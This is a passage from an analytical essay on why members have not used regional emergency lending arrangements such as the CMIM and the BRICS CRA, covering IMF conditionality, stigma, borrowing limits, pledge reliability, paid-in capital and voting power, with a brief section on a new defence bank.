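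Before the last increase, lenders had gained another form of protection through a June 2020 amendment that gave the CMIM a general legal basis for setting its own conditions, as the Philippine central bank explains in *Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization*. The amendment also made the length of IMF-linked loans more flexible so that they could match the Fund's programmes, according to AMRO (2020).

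AMRO has since surveyed whether the region is ready to go beyond 40 percent. It found strengths as well as areas that need more work, and members will repeat the survey every three years from 2027. Regional conditions may not feel very different to a borrower, though, because AMRO wants its framework to be coherent with the IMF's approach while keeping its own assessment independent. A government that objects to the substance of the IMF's advice would gain little from getting similar advice from AMRO.

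Because members also doubled the size of the CMIM in 2014, the amount each could borrow without the IMF quadrupled. The Philippines' limit rose from about 2.3 billion dollars in 2010 to 9.1 billion in 2021. If the IMF link were the main obstacle, we would expect at least some interest as it loosened, but no member borrowed when the share available without the IMF was 20, 30 or 40 percent. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because few members have been short of dollars since 2021. Laos has been short of them, but it can borrow only a tiny amount from the CMIM.

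The BRICS countries made a similar choice when they created the CRA in 2014. Its treaty lets a member draw 30 percent of its limit without an IMF programme. To draw the other 70 percent, the member must show that it has an IMF arrangement with policy conditions and is meeting them. Even for the first 30 percent, it must be up to date with its ordinary IMF membership duties, such as providing economic data and submitting to regular reviews. The BRICS countries wanted an alternative to the IMF but still relied on it to vet borrowers. This is easier to understand from the lenders' side, because China had promised by far the most money and the CRA had no research office that could examine a borrower or design a programme for it.

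### Too big a crisis for the de-linked portion

According to AMRO, a member can use the de-linked portion only when its financing needs remain within the 40 percent threshold. On this account, a Philippine government that needed 9 billion dollars could request all of it without an IMF programme. If it needed 12 billion, it could not take 9 billion from its neighbours and look for the other 3 billion later, but would have to consider an IMF programme, with the conditions and headlines it had hoped to avoid.

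Members built the regional arrangement partly to depend less on the IMF, but in a large crisis, when a government most wants an alternative, the rules still require it to go to the Fund. Once it has an IMF loan, often alongside money from other lenders, the regional loan is worth less to it.

The contract may be more generous than AMRO's description. *Chiang Mai Initiative Multilateralization*, from the Philippine central bank, reproduces a definition that caps the total a member can have outstanding when it has no IMF programme and the deputies do not expect one "in the very near future". The definition limits the loan but does not mention the size of the member's need. Under that wording, a member with a 12 billion dollar gap might borrow 9 billion and cover the rest from its reserves or a bilateral swap. AMRO may be describing the operational guidelines that accompany the contract, or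 how it expects the deputies to apply them. Either way, a finance ministry planning for a crisis would want to know who decides how large its need is, because a slightly higher estimate could disqualify it from the whole loan.

Members kept the limit tight as what AMRO calls a "de-facto safeguard" for access to the de-linked portion, especially in the CMIM's early years, when it had no framework for setting its own conditions. A member with a small, short-lived problem is more likely to repay, so its neighbours can more readily risk lending to it.

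Two of the governments that borrowed elsewhere in 2020 had needs above the threshold. Myanmar sought about 700 million dollars, more than its entire CMIM limit of 600 million, and only 30 percent of that limit was then available without an IMF programme. South Africa borrowed 4.3 billion from the IMF, and could have drawn 3 billion from the CRA without an IMF programme. The size of each government's need would alone explain why it did not rely on the CMIM or the CRA.

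But neither government accepted an ordinary IMF programme. South Africa borrowed through the Rapid Financing Instrument, an emergency loan that also provided most of Myanmar's money that June. *The Rapid Financing Instrument (RFI)*, published by the IMF, describes a single payment that the borrower repays within three and a quarter to five years. The Fund sometimes asks for certain steps before it lends, but it sets no programme conditions and holds no reviews afterwards. Both governments were evidently willing to be seen borrowing from the IMF when the terms were light. This supports the view that conditions matter, and suggests that stigma alone does not keep borrowers away.

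The Rapid Financing Instrument, which South Africa chose, has no continuing conditions, so it is probably not the kind of IMF arrangement that gives a member access to the other 70 percent of its CRA limit. South Africa would probably have had to accept an IMF loan with stricter conditions before it could borrow more from its BRICS partners.

Abolishing the IMF link would remove this problem for borrowers, but it might create one for lenders. According to the New Bagehot Project's summary, the AMRO working paper by Kadogawa and colleagues gave several reasons why nobody had used the CMIM, including the stigma of the IMF link, a lack of conditionality, doubts about whether the CMIM was ready to operate, and uncertainty over whether lenders would approve a swap. The complaints about the IMF link and the lack of conditionality may come from opposite sides of the loan. Borrowers fear the IMF's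 conditions, but lenders have less reason to expect repayment without any conditions, so easing the terms could make it less certain that they would vote to approve a swap.

### Stigma as a separate cause

Stigma is the harm a country expects to its standing with markets or voters if it is seen asking for help. It often accompanies a lender's conditions, but a government could be willing to accept those conditions and still dread announcing that it had asked for help.

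Stigma arises in markets because investors don't know exactly how many of a central bank's dollars are free to spend, or how bad the banks' debts are. If they believe that only governments in serious trouble apply for emergency credit, they will treat an application as bad news and sell the currency. A government with manageable problems therefore doesn't apply. Only the weakest countries then apply, which confirms what investors believed.

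Voters may be harder to persuade than investors. In Indonesia, Thailand and South Korea, many people associate the IMF with the hardship of 1997 and 1998, and a finance minister who borrowed from it again would have to explain why. A CMIM loan tied to an IMF programme would carry the same association, even though the dollars came from Japan or China.

Secrecy only partly solves the problem of stigma, because a credit line can't calm investors who have never heard of it. The CMIM agreement contains a confidentiality clause. According to the New Bagehot Project, members gave the deputies more freedom in 2020 to publicise a drawing, to strengthen market confidence, and to share information with outsiders such as the IMF. The change makes sense for a fund meant to reassure markets, but it is less appealing to a government whose main worry is publicity.

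The IMF has offered several loans with few or none of its usual conditions. Because these loans still carried the IMF's name, they help separate the effect of stigma from the effect of conditions.

The IMF created the Contingent Credit Line in April 1999 for countries that had sound policies but might suffer from panic elsewhere. A country had to qualify in advance. If trouble came, the IMF's board would hold another review before releasing money and could attach conditions to part of it. No country applied, even after the Fund lowered the cost and simplified the second review in 2000, so the board let the line expire in November 2003. Governments had reason to fear that applying would look like an admission of weakness. Qualifying also created a new risk. If the IMF later decided that a qualified country no longer met its standards, investors would learn from a source they took seriously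 that the country's policies had deteriorated.

The Contingent Credit Line is an imperfect test because it kept some scope for later conditions. The IMF's Short-Term Liquidity Facility had no such conditions. The IMF approved it on 29 October 2008, the same day the Federal Reserve announced its swap lines for South Korea and Singapore. A country with a strong record could borrow up to five times its quota for three months, and take two more loans within a year. No country used this facility either, and the IMF replaced it in March 2009.

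Stigma may have been the reason, but the loan also had practical defects. Its three-month term was very short for a borrower that didn't know when markets would reopen. Governments couldn't hold the facility in reserve as insurance. The Federal Reserve had also just offered dollars on better terms to four of the most obvious candidates, giving lines to Brazil, Mexico and the two Asian countries on the same day.

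The replacement was the Flexible Credit Line. It also required a strong record and set no conditions after approval, but it had no fixed size limit, gave borrowers up to five years to repay, and let governments hold a line without drawing on it. Within seven weeks the IMF had approved lines for Mexico, Poland and Colombia. Mexico's was the largest, at about 47 billion dollars. None of the three needed to draw on its line at the time.

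The Short-Term Liquidity Facility and the Flexible Credit Line had much the same policy terms, but the first attracted nobody and the second attracted three countries almost immediately. Conditions can't explain that difference, and neither can the IMF's name, which both facilities carried. The Flexible Credit Line's larger size and longer repayment period probably explain most of it. Timing may have helped too, because the three governments applied in quick succession and each could point to the others as reputable fellow applicants.

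Chile later provided a similar, smaller comparison. In 2020 the IMF introduced a Short-Term Liquidity Line, another loan for countries with very strong policies. According to an IMF table of lending terms, a country can borrow up to 145 percent of its quota for 12 months, and can borrow again within that period if it repays. In May 2022 Chile became the first country to sign up, for about $3.5 billion. That August it replaced the line with a Flexible Credit Line of about $18.5 billion. Its government was willing to deal with the IMF in both months, and chose the larger and longer loan once it was available.

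This evidence comes from only a few credit lines, offered in very different markets. The first three countries to take the Flexible Credit Line also had extra encouragement, because G20 leaders promised in April 2009 to greatly enlarge the IMF's resources. That made the Fund look stronger and more fashionable than it had in October 2008. None of the three was a CMIM member, so stigma could still be worse in East Asia. Even so, the failures of 1999 and 2008 show that removing or reducing later conditions isn't enough to attract borrowers.

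The pandemic showed that easier terms can help a great deal in the right circumstances. Dozens of governments took emergency loans from the IMF in 2020. They had no programme conditions to meet after receiving the money, and because the virus had hit every country, investors could infer very little about a government's competence from its request for help. Conditions and stigma were both unusually weak, so it is hard to say how much each had mattered before.

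### The Rapid Financing Facility

The CMIM's new facility lends to members hit by a shock they did not cause, with no qualification test beforehand and no policy conditions afterwards. Head Topics' *ASEAN+3 Launches Rapid Financing Facility to Boost Regional Liquidity* (2026) reports AMRO's explanation that a full programme would be unnecessary in such an emergency and could not be ready in time.

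The focus on outside shocks also weakens the moral hazard objection, since the prospect of a cheap loan doesn't make a typhoon more likely. Other cases are less clear. An oil shock, for instance, comes from outside but does more damage to a country that has spent years subsidising petrol. The governor of the Philippine central bank, Eli Remolona, has linked the changes to the economic fallout from the war in the Middle East, so he seems to think an energy shock would qualify.

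The amounts are modest and the IMF link remains. According to The Philippine Star, a member can borrow up to 20 percent of its overall CMIM limit without an IMF programme and up to 50 percent with one. For the Philippines, that means about 4.6 billion or 11.4 billion dollars. *ASEAN+3 to Launch Funding Facility for Future Disasters*, published by the US-ASEAN Business Council in January 2024, described the plan as emergency money worth up to half of a member's limit, without conditionality. In the version now in force, a member can borrow that much only if it has an IMF programme, which will normally have its own conditions.

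After an outside shock, a Philippine government without an IMF programme can now request up to 4.6 billion dollars from the new facility with no policy conditions. For amounts between that and 9.1 billion, it can apply to the older Stability Facility, where the deputies may set conditions. Above 9.1 billion it still needs an IMF programme, so the new facility has eased the terms only for small emergencies.

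A lender may replace up to half of its dollar contribution with renminbi or yen, and the borrower can ask to exchange what it receives. This makes lending easier for a central bank that wants to conserve its dollars, but it could inconvenience a borrower that has to repay a dollar bond that week.

Members were slow to set up this fast loan. Their deputies agreed on the plan in December 2023 and ministers approved it in May 2025, but the last signature came only a week before the revised agreement took effect (The Korea Times, *Revised regional currency swap arrangement takes effect*, 2026). Changing a contract among thirteen countries differs from approving a loan under it, so the delay is poor evidence of how quickly a borrower would get its money.

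If conditions are what kept members away, some member should apply after the next suitable shock. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be a member that suffered an outside shock, needed less than its 20 percent cap for a short period, and borrowed elsewhere, especially from the IMF's Rapid Financing Instrument. That instrument's policy terms are almost the same, so a government that preferred it to its neighbours' money could hardly be avoiding conditions or the embarrassment of dealing with the Fund. According to the IMF, the instrument normally provides up to 50 percent of quota a year, or 80 percent after a disaster that does damage worth at least a fifth of the country's annual output.

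The borrower might, however, want more time to repay. *'재해·팬데믹' 때 신속 자금지원…아세안+3 금융안전망 강화*, by the Korean journalist 오, describes the new facility as a small, short-term programme for temporary shocks, whereas the IMF gives borrowers several years. A long-lasting problem like Laos's, or a need far above the cap, would therefore be a poor test of the facility. If South Korea took dollars from the Federal Reserve again, that would show only that it still had a better alternative.

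A loan from the new facility would be an achievement for the CMIM, but it would not show why members had stayed away before. The facility is meant to be faster as well as free of conditions, and borrowing after a typhoon is less embarrassing than borrowing after a banking crisis, so any of these differences could explain the change. The Nation's *Japan, China, South Korea, ASEAN enhance regional financial safety net* (2025), a Reuters report, gives another reason members stayed away, which is that they turned to sources with simpler decision-making, such as bilateral swap lines. The new facility does not entirely remove that difficulty, because the other members still have to approve a request. If a country does not use it in a suitable emergency, the approval process will be a more likely reason than the policy terms.

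No loan request had become public by late November 2026. The deputies met in Kyoto on 25 and 26 November, two weeks after the facility took effect, and discussed developing the CMIM further, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to co-chair vice finance ministers meeting of ASEAN+3 next year* (2026). Neither that report nor Thời báo Tài chính Việt Nam's *Hội nghị AFCDM+3* mentions a loan. Members had had little time to make a request, and they could also be keeping one confidential. But the pressure to borrow may be easing. At the meeting, AMRO forecast that the region would grow by 4.2 percent in 2026, partly because the energy shock was smaller than expected.

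## How much money there is, and whether it has been paid in

People who say that a body has "thin resources" may mean that the whole pool is too small, that each member can borrow too little of it, or that members have promised money but may not pay it. These problems need different remedies. The CMIM's members have promised far more than its Southeast Asian members could borrow even if they all applied at once. But the most that Laos could borrow is less than half of the debt payments it postponed in 2023.

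### What one member can borrow

A CMIM member's borrowing limit is its promised contribution times its purchasing multiple. According to AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2025), the multiple is 0.5 for China and Japan, 1 for South Korea, 2.5 for the five largest ASEAN contributors and 5 for the other five ASEAN members. Poorer members can therefore borrow much more than they promise, while China and Japan can borrow only half of what they promise. The CRA works the same way, with multiples of 0.5 for China, 2 for South Africa and 1 for the others.

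The table applies these multiples to five countries, in billions of dollars. The last two columns show the Rapid Financing Facility's caps, which The Philippine Star reports as 20 and 50 percent of the limit.

| Member and arrangement | Promise | Limit | Without an IMF programme | Rapid facility, no IMF programme | Rapid facility, with IMF programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, CMIM | 9.10 | 22.76 | 9.10 | 4.55 | 11.38 |
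| Vietnam, CMIM | 2.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Laos, CMIM | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| South Korea, CMIM | 38.40 | 38.40 | 15.36 | 7.68 | 19.20 |
| South Africa, CRA | 5.00 | 10.00 | 3.00 | none | none |

A member can't add these amounts together. AMRO explains that a member's total drawings from the two older facilities must stay within a single overall limit. The same presumably applies to the new facility, since its caps are fractions of that limit.

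The Philippines' reserves fell from a record of about 113 billion dollars in February 2026 to 98 billion in October, according to Daily Tribune's *BSP says reserve slide is ‘scary’ but manageable* (2026). When a senator asked the central bank governor, Eli Remolona, whether the fall was scary, he said it was, but that the country was still fairly safe. Xinhua's *Philippine foreign reserves decline to 98 bln USD in October* (2026) reports that the remaining reserves would pay for 6.1 months of imports, which implies an import bill of about 16 billion a month. At that rate, the 9.1 billion that the Philippines could borrow without an IMF programme would pay for 17 days of imports. The full limit would pay for about six weeks, and the Rapid Financing Facility without the IMF for about nine days.

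This comparison makes the loan look smaller than it is, because a country in trouble still earns dollars from exports and from workers abroad, and has to find only the difference between what comes in and what goes out. The Philippine balance-of-payments deficit for January to October was 10.6 billion dollars, so a loan of 9.1 billion would have covered most of it. Reserves fell by more than the deficit, partly because the central bank's gold lost value. The CMIM could therefore have given the Philippines substantial help without the IMF.

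But the Philippines did not need it. Its reserves would have to fall by about another 50 billion dollars to reach the conventional minimum of three months of imports. The central bank has also let the peso fall by almost 10 percent since the conflict began and sells dollars only when the market is very volatile. The country lost reserves fast enough to count as an episode under the earlier test, but it managed with its own money, so the verdict for now is "unneeded".

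In 2008 the Federal Reserve gave South Korea a 30 billion dollar line, and the country drew more than 16 billion of it. Today South Korea could borrow slightly less than that, 15.4 billion, from the CMIM without an IMF programme. When the CMIM took effect in 2010, the figure was only 3.8 billion, because the CMIM was half its present size and members could borrow just 20 percent of their limits without a programme. The Federal Reserve also creates the dollars it lends, whereas the CMIM's lenders have to take them from their own reserves, which they may want to keep in a crisis.

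The CRA looks even smaller when compared with past IMF loans. Steil and Walker, in *Is the BRICS Contingent Reserve Arrangement a Substitute for the IMF?*, calculate that Brazil, Russia and India could each draw 5.4 billion dollars without an IMF programme, which they call "chicken feed". The IMF approved about 38 billion dollars in loans to Russia during the 1990s and about 30 billion to Brazil in 2002 alone, and private flows to emerging markets have grown enormously since. Their comparison is a little unfair, because Brazil could draw 18 billion from the CRA if it also had an IMF programme. But Vladimir Putin had presented the CRA as protection for the members' economies, and the larger sum would not spare a member from having to go to the IMF.

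Members could do the most good at the least cost by raising the limits of the smallest countries. Cambodia, Myanmar, Brunei and Laos can borrow a combined 2.4 billion dollars. Quadrupling their limits would add 7.2 billion to that, or 3 percent of the CMIM's total. Laos would need a multiple of a little over 11, instead of 5, to borrow the 670 million dollars that it postponed paying in 2023. Even then, it could draw only 40 percent of that amount without an IMF programme, and it would have to repay the loan quickly. According to AMRO, members have been studying "flexible purchasing multiples". Lenders' caution is presumably the obstacle, since the countries with the lowest limits are also among the likeliest to have trouble repaying.

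### When several members borrow at once

A pool of promises shrinks as members draw on it, because a country that needs dollars can't also lend them. Suppose that *n* members have each promised an amount *c*, and that *k* of them borrow and stop lending. The remaining *n* − *k* members can supply (*n* − *k*)*c* in total. If the borrowers share it equally, each can receive at most

(*n* − *k*)*c* / *k*.

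If ten members have each promised 10 billion dollars and borrowers do not contribute, a single borrower could in principle receive 90 billion. Two could receive 40 billion each, five 10 billion each, eight only 2.5 billion each, and ten nothing.

In practice each member can also borrow no more than its promise times a multiple *m*. The pool becomes the tighter constraint when (*n* − *k*)/*k* is less than *m*, or equivalently when *k* is greater than *n*/(1 + *m*). In the example, a multiple of 2.5 gives each member a limit of 25 billion dollars. The pool can pay two borrowers in full, but with three it has only 23.3 billion for each. Generous multiples therefore suit a group whose members get into trouble one at a time, but are misleading when all the members depend on, say, the price of oil.

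Members promise different amounts, so the outcome depends on who is borrowing. The next table, in billions of dollars, assumes that every borrower asks for its full limit and that borrowers do not lend. The second assumption follows the CRA treaty (BRICS, 2016), under which an approved loan suspends the borrower's duty to contribute to later ones. The CMIM agreement is not public, but a borrower there would be an obvious candidate for the "escape" procedure.

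| Who borrows | Combined limits | Promised by everyone else | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIM: the Philippines | 22.8 | 230.9 | Individual limit |
| CMIM: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand | 129.4 | 165.2 | Individual limits |
| CMIM: all ten ASEAN members | 126.2 | 192.0 | Individual limits |
| CMIM: all ten ASEAN members, with Japan not lending | 126.2 | 115.2 | The pool |
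| CMIM: all ten ASEAN members and South Korea | 164.6 | 153.6 | The pool |
| CRA: South Africa | 10.0 | 95.0 | Individual limit |
| CRA: Brazil, India and Russia | 54.0 | 46.0 | The pool |
| CRA: everyone except China | 64.0 | 41.0 | The pool |

The 1997 crisis hit the five countries in the second row hardest. If they applied together today, the other members' promises would cover all their limits with 36 billion dollars to spare. The CMIM can withstand a shock across Southeast Asia because four-fifths of the promises come from China, Japan and South Korea. In such a shock, it would run short if China or Japan refused to lend, or if any of the three also needed help. If Japan refused, the ASEAN members could still receive about 91 percent of their limits. If Japan borrowed alongside them, that would fall to about 70 percent.

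The CRA is more fragile. A fall in commodity prices or a flight from emerging markets could easily hit Brazil, Russia and South Africa together. If India needed help too, China would be the only lender, and the money it has promised would cover 64 percent of what the others could request. If every request were cut by the same proportion, South Africa would get 6.4 billion dollars instead of 10 billion. The treaty has no rule for dividing the money in a shortage, so a country that applied early might get more than one that waited.

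The advertised totals also overstate how much these arrangements can lend. Members that are borrowing don't lend, so at most about 155 billion of the CMIM's 240 billion dollars could be on loan at one time, and at most 46 billion of the CRA's 100 billion.

For loans without an IMF programme, however, the CMIM's pool is more than big enough. All ten ASEAN members together could borrow 50.5 billion dollars on those terms, and Japan alone has promised 76.8 billion. AMRO cites an IMF finding that worldwide demand for emergency money could rise by about 50 percent relative to the 2008 crisis, but enlarging the CMIM's total would help a borrower only if its own limit rose too. Limits did rise when members doubled the total in 2014, because each country's promise doubled and the multiples that set the limits stayed the same.

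### Why a promise can fail

These calculations assume that lenders will pay what they have promised. The CRA has no more money in hand than the CMIM does. Its treaty states that commitments "shall not involve outright transfers of funds" and that each member keeps full ownership of the money it has promised.

Members of the CMIM promised their contributions by exchanging letters. AMRO's summary of the 2010 agreement lists the cases in which a member can decline to contribute without the deputies' approval: an extraordinary event, force majeure, or a domestic law that prevents it from lending. In the CRA, a member can opt out if its balance of payments and reserves justify it, or because of an event such as a war or natural disaster, but it must supply information to support its case. The other members then cover its share, up to the amounts they have promised.

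Both clauses are reasonable, since no finance minister would sign a treaty that forced the country to provide dollars during its own crisis. But they excuse lenders just when several members are likely to need loans. South Korea, for example, has promised $38.4 billion to the CMIM, but badly needed dollars itself in 2008.

Some lenders may be unable to pay even if they want to. Russia has promised $18 billion to the CRA, whose swaps are in US dollars. In 2022 the United States barred dealings with Russia's central bank, which made that promise very hard to keep. South Africa could still borrow its full $10 billion from the remaining lenders, but a larger group of borrowers would have less to draw on.

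The penalties for refusing to lend are weak. A CRA member that breaks its obligations may lose the right to borrow, lose its vote or have to leave. China, which has promised the most and has little reason to expect to ever borrow, would lose little by being denied a loan. The CRA could not sue anyone, because the treaty gives it no legal personality. Members could take each other to arbitration, but a borrower would need its dollars long before the arbitration ended.

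Governments in East Asia have seen a large pledge go unpaid. Han (2023) recounts in *The CMI and CMIM* that the IMF could not provide enough money, or provide it quickly enough, to contain the 1997 crisis. That December, the United States, Japan and other governments pledged more than 20 billion dollars to South Korea as a "second line of defence" behind the loans from the IMF and the development banks. They never paid it out, though strictly speaking they did not break their word, because they had described the money as a reserve to use if the main loans were not enough. But investors could not be sure what would trigger the payment, and South Korea could not spend the money.

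A CMIM loan would also be cumbersome to assemble. If the Philippines borrowed 9.1 billion dollars and every other participant contributed in proportion to its pledge, the loan would require thirteen separate swaps. Japan and China (with Hong Kong) would each provide about 3 billion dollars, South Korea about 1.5 billion, and Laos 2.4 million. If Japan dropped out and the others covered its contribution, South Korea's share would rise to almost 2.3 billion, when it might be worried about its own reserves.

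The lenders may still provide the money. They have a strong interest in preventing a neighbour's crisis from spreading, and they have rehearsed the procedure every year. The seventeenth test run, which is to include actual transfers, would check the payment system, but not how Japan or China would behave in a panic. This uncertainty makes it risky for a country even to ask. If the request becomes public and the loan is late or smaller than expected, the country has revealed its weakness for little benefit.

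### Paying the money in advance

The direct remedy is for members to pay in money before anyone needs it. ASEAN+3 governments have been discussing this option, called paid-in capital, for the CMIM. Members would contribute to a new legal entity with its own balance sheet. That entity would lend directly to a country in trouble, replacing the thirteen swaps.

AMRO's *From Concept to Consensus* supports the change by arguing that a fund that already holds the money can lend quickly, and that investors don't have to guess who will contribute. Such a fund can also manage risk in one place and lend for longer, since swaps limit how long and how flexibly the CMIM can help. Ministers agreed on the potential benefits in May 2024. A year later they decided to focus on a model based on the IMF, in which members pay in reserve assets, their own currencies or both.

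Paid-in capital makes the money more certain, but each borrower still gains less when a shock hits many members at once. Suppose ten members each pay in $2 billion and five of them need help. The fund holds $20 billion and can lend $4 billion to each borrower. Half of that is money the borrower paid in and could have kept in its reserves, so its net gain from belonging is $2 billion. In general, if each member pays in *p*, the net gain for each of *k* borrowers is (*n* − *k*)*p*/*k*, the same formula as before with *p* in place of *c*. Governments will pay in much less than they will promise, so the new fund could easily be smaller than the present one, though more reliable.

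How much smaller the fund would be is undecided. To lend all ten ASEAN members what they can now borrow without an IMF programme, it would need about 50 billion dollars in usable currency, or 21 percent of the present promises. If members paid in only 5 percent, it would hold 12 billion, enough to lend the Philippines 9.1 billion but not to lend Thailand the same amount as well. Contributions in local currencies would reduce the burden on reserves but be of little use to a borrower with a dollar debt. If half of the 12 billion were in pesos, baht and similar currencies, the fund would have about 6 billion for that borrower. Members could keep the swap promises as a second layer behind the fund, and the ministers do speak of a transition to "include" paid-in capital.

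### Whether the money still counts as reserves

Central banks also object that paying into a regional fund could lower their published reserves. The IMF counts foreign assets as reserves only if a country's monetary authorities control them and can readily use them, and money handed over to a fund may no longer qualify. If the Philippines had paid in $1 billion in October 2026, its published reserves might have been $97 billion instead of $98 billion, at a time when senators were asking the governor where the dollars had gone. Investors and rating agencies watch the same figure, so a contribution meant to protect the country could make it look slightly weaker in normal times.

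IMF members can count part of what they pay in as reserves. A country normally pays a quarter of its quota in widely accepted foreign currency and the rest in its own. In return for the foreign currency, it receives a claim on the Fund that it can use without conditions whenever it has a balance-of-payments need. Because the claim is so easy to use, it counts as part of the country's reserves. According to Asia Business Daily, ASEAN+3 members chose the IMF-type model because it is more likely to allow their paid-in capital to count as reserves too. A working group led by the central banks of South Korea and Malaysia is handling the question.

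A contribution counts as reserves only if the contributor can get it back quickly, but the borrower wants to be sure that the contributor can't. The IMF can usually satisfy both because it has nearly 200 members, so when one wants its money back, others can take its place. A fund with fourteen contributors in one region would find that harder, especially when they were all short of dollars. The CRA has a similar problem. Its treaty lets a lender under pressure ask for early repayment, and the other lenders then take over its share. This works only while enough of them are not under pressure themselves.

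The fund would probably have to keep a good part of its money in safe assets that it could sell quickly. That would make members' claims safer but leave less to lend. It would also need strict lending rules, since a claim on a fund full of bad loans would be of little use as a reserve asset. AMRO likewise considers strong safeguards and governance crucial for recognition. ASEAN+3 ministers reported "considerable progress" in talks with IMF staff on recognition, but did not announce that the IMF had agreed to it (ASEAN+3, 2026).

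### What members had agreed by May 2026

At the same meeting in Samarkand on 3 May 2026, the ministers endorsed a roadmap with a flexible timeline for discussing the new structure. *The ASEAN+3 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors’ Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Finance, says the roadmap sets out the agenda and process for future discussion. Members had agreed on three of four principles for the legal entity that would hold the money. The ministers told their deputies to build consensus on the fourth, sound governance, and to narrow the design options once they had endorsed all four.

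The joint statement doesn't spell out the principles, but the economists C.P. Chandrasekhar and Jayati Ghosh do in a column that month, *ASEAN’s elusive search for Financial Safety*. They write that members have agreed that the entity should be independent of the member countries, employ expert staff, and coordinate its monitoring of economies well with its lending. The missing principle concerns who makes decisions and who oversees them. Chandrasekhar and Ghosh attribute the delay to divergent national interests, which is plausible, though the ministers gave no reason.

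Governance would understandably be the last principle to settle. Under the swap system, a lender that loses a vote still has its dollars and may be able to avoid lending them. Once it has paid them into a fund, its vote is its main protection. China and Japan pledged equal amounts to the CMIM, and neither would want to hand over billions to an institution that the other could control.

Chandrasekhar and Ghosh doubt that paid-in capital would change much by itself. They think members stayed away mainly because of the link to the IMF, and they expect little use of the new fund unless it can decide on loans without relying on the IMF's monitoring. The record of IMF facilities suggests that they give the IMF link too much weight, but they are right to doubt that paid-in capital would change much by itself. Paying in the money removes doubt about whether lenders will deliver after a vote, but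 borrowers remain just as unsure how the vote will go.

The Rapid Financing Facility changed none of this, because its loans depend on the same promises.

### A bank with most of its capital still to find

The much newer Defence, Security and Resilience Bank (DSRB) shows the gap between announced and available money. It is meant to provide governments and companies with long-term loans for defence, supply chains and infrastructure, not emergency funding. Negotiators agreed on its founding articles in Montréal in April 2026, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). In a declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada during the NATO summit in Ankara that July, the leaders of Albania, Belgium, Canada, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine announced that they intended to establish the bank.

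The nine countries signed the articles in Luxembourg on 30 November. Global Times' *9 countries sign agreement to launch defense bank* (2026), reporting on a joint declaration released by Canada's finance department, gives the bank's authorised capital as 100 billion euros. Authorised capital is the most that a bank may raise from its members under its charter, and the members have not provided or even promised all of it. WAM's *Nine countries sign agreement to establish €100 billion defence bank* (2026) divides the target into 20 billion euros of paid-in capital and 80 billion of callable capital.

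Callable capital is money that members promise to pay if the bank can't repay its debts. It resembles the promises behind the CMIM, but a development bank relies on it much less. The CMIM can't lend until its members deliver the money, whereas the DSRB would lend money borrowed from investors, and its members would have to pay only if it were close to failing. The promise reassures investors, who then lend to the bank at lower interest rates, but only if the governments making it are good credit risks. It therefore matters a great deal which countries join.

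So far the bank has secured preliminary commitments of just over 4 billion euros, against a target of 20 billion in paid-in capital, according to a Reuters figure in Fakti's *Nine countries establish bank to finance defence* (2026). It is unclear whether the 4 billion counts only money to be paid in or whole subscriptions. Luxembourg, for example, will subscribe 400 million euros but pay in only 80 million. If the 4 billion is all to be paid in, the bank has commitments for about a fifth of its target. If it includes whole subscriptions and every member pays in the same share as Luxembourg, the bank would receive only about 800 million.

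France, Germany and the United Kingdom are not among the founders. Germany took part in the talks as an observer, and Britain is developing its own scheme. A news report carried by Euronext mentions worries about how much capital countries would have to commit, how the bank would be governed and whether it would duplicate existing schemes. Some potential members also doubted that it could lend more cheaply than highly rated governments can already borrow. This is a serious problem for recruitment, because a country like Germany would strengthen the bank's credit but has little reason to borrow from it, while a country with a weaker rating would gain more from the loans but offer less as a guarantor.

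Lithuania says it intends to join, and other countries can become founding members until 31 January 2027. The bank aims to open that year, after its members ratify the articles. Until they do, its capital consists of preliminary commitments. The money in its account when it makes its first loan will be the first reliable measure of its size.

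## Who founds the body, who runs it and who can say yes

Even a fully funded body can't lend until someone approves a request. In the CMIM, the governments with most of the votes are unlikely ever to need a loan. In the CRA, central bankers mainly make the decision, and one negotiator says they never wanted the arrangement to do much. A borrower that doubts its request would be approved has good reason not to make one, however generous the written terms.

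### How the votes add up

The CMIM gives each of its thirteen member countries 3.2 basic votes, plus one vote for every billion dollars it has promised. Hong Kong counts as part of China and gets no basic votes of its own. The percentages below follow from AMRO's table of contributions and voting power.

| Member | Share of the money promised | Share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| China, with Hong Kong | 32.0 | 28.4 |
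| Japan | 32.0 | 28.4 |
| South Korea | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand (each) | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Vietnam | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Cambodia, Myanmar, Brunei, Laos (each) | 0.1 or less | 1.2 |

A loan needs two-thirds of the votes, and no member has enough to block one alone. If Japan opposed a loan, China, South Korea and the ten ASEAN countries could approve it with 71.6 percent. It would still pass if one of the five larger ASEAN members also voted against it, but not if two did. The same is true if China objects instead of Japan. If China and Japan disagree, all of ASEAN plus either of them has only 56.8 percent, so approval also requires South Korea's votes. China, Japan and South Korea can approve a loan without any ASEAN votes, while the ten ASEAN countries, the most likely borrowers, can neither approve nor block one by themselves.

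In practice, nobody would want to outvote Japan on a loan for which Japan was supplying a third of the dollars. A finance ministry thinking of applying would almost certainly consult Japan and China first, and drop the idea if they discouraged it. Such a conversation would leave no public record, so governments could have dropped plans to apply during the CMIM's sixteen years without a request, though there is no evidence of any particular case.

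China and Japan agreed on equal shares after a long quarrel, which was the main obstacle to merging the bilateral swaps into one contract. Japan wanted the largest share because it had the region's largest economy and had promised the most under the old swaps. China had the largest reserves and was about to overtake Japan's economy, as it did in 2010, and it refused to accept a smaller share than Japan's. The solution gave Japan 32 percent and China 28.5 percent, and brought in Hong Kong with 3.5 percent to make the two sides equal. Hong Kong gets no basic votes, so the two sides have equal voting power as well.

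China and Japan also had to split the first three-year term as director of AMRO. Wei Benhua of China served the first year and Yoichi Nemoto of Japan served the other two. Every director since has been Chinese or Japanese.

Neither government was asked to pay anything during this dispute, so they were mostly fighting over rank. Parity settled the dispute but left the arrangement without a leader that could get a loan approved in a crisis. A region with one dominant lender would have other problems, such as borrowers' fear of depending on it, but borrowers would know whom to ask for a loan.

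### Lending to a neighbour

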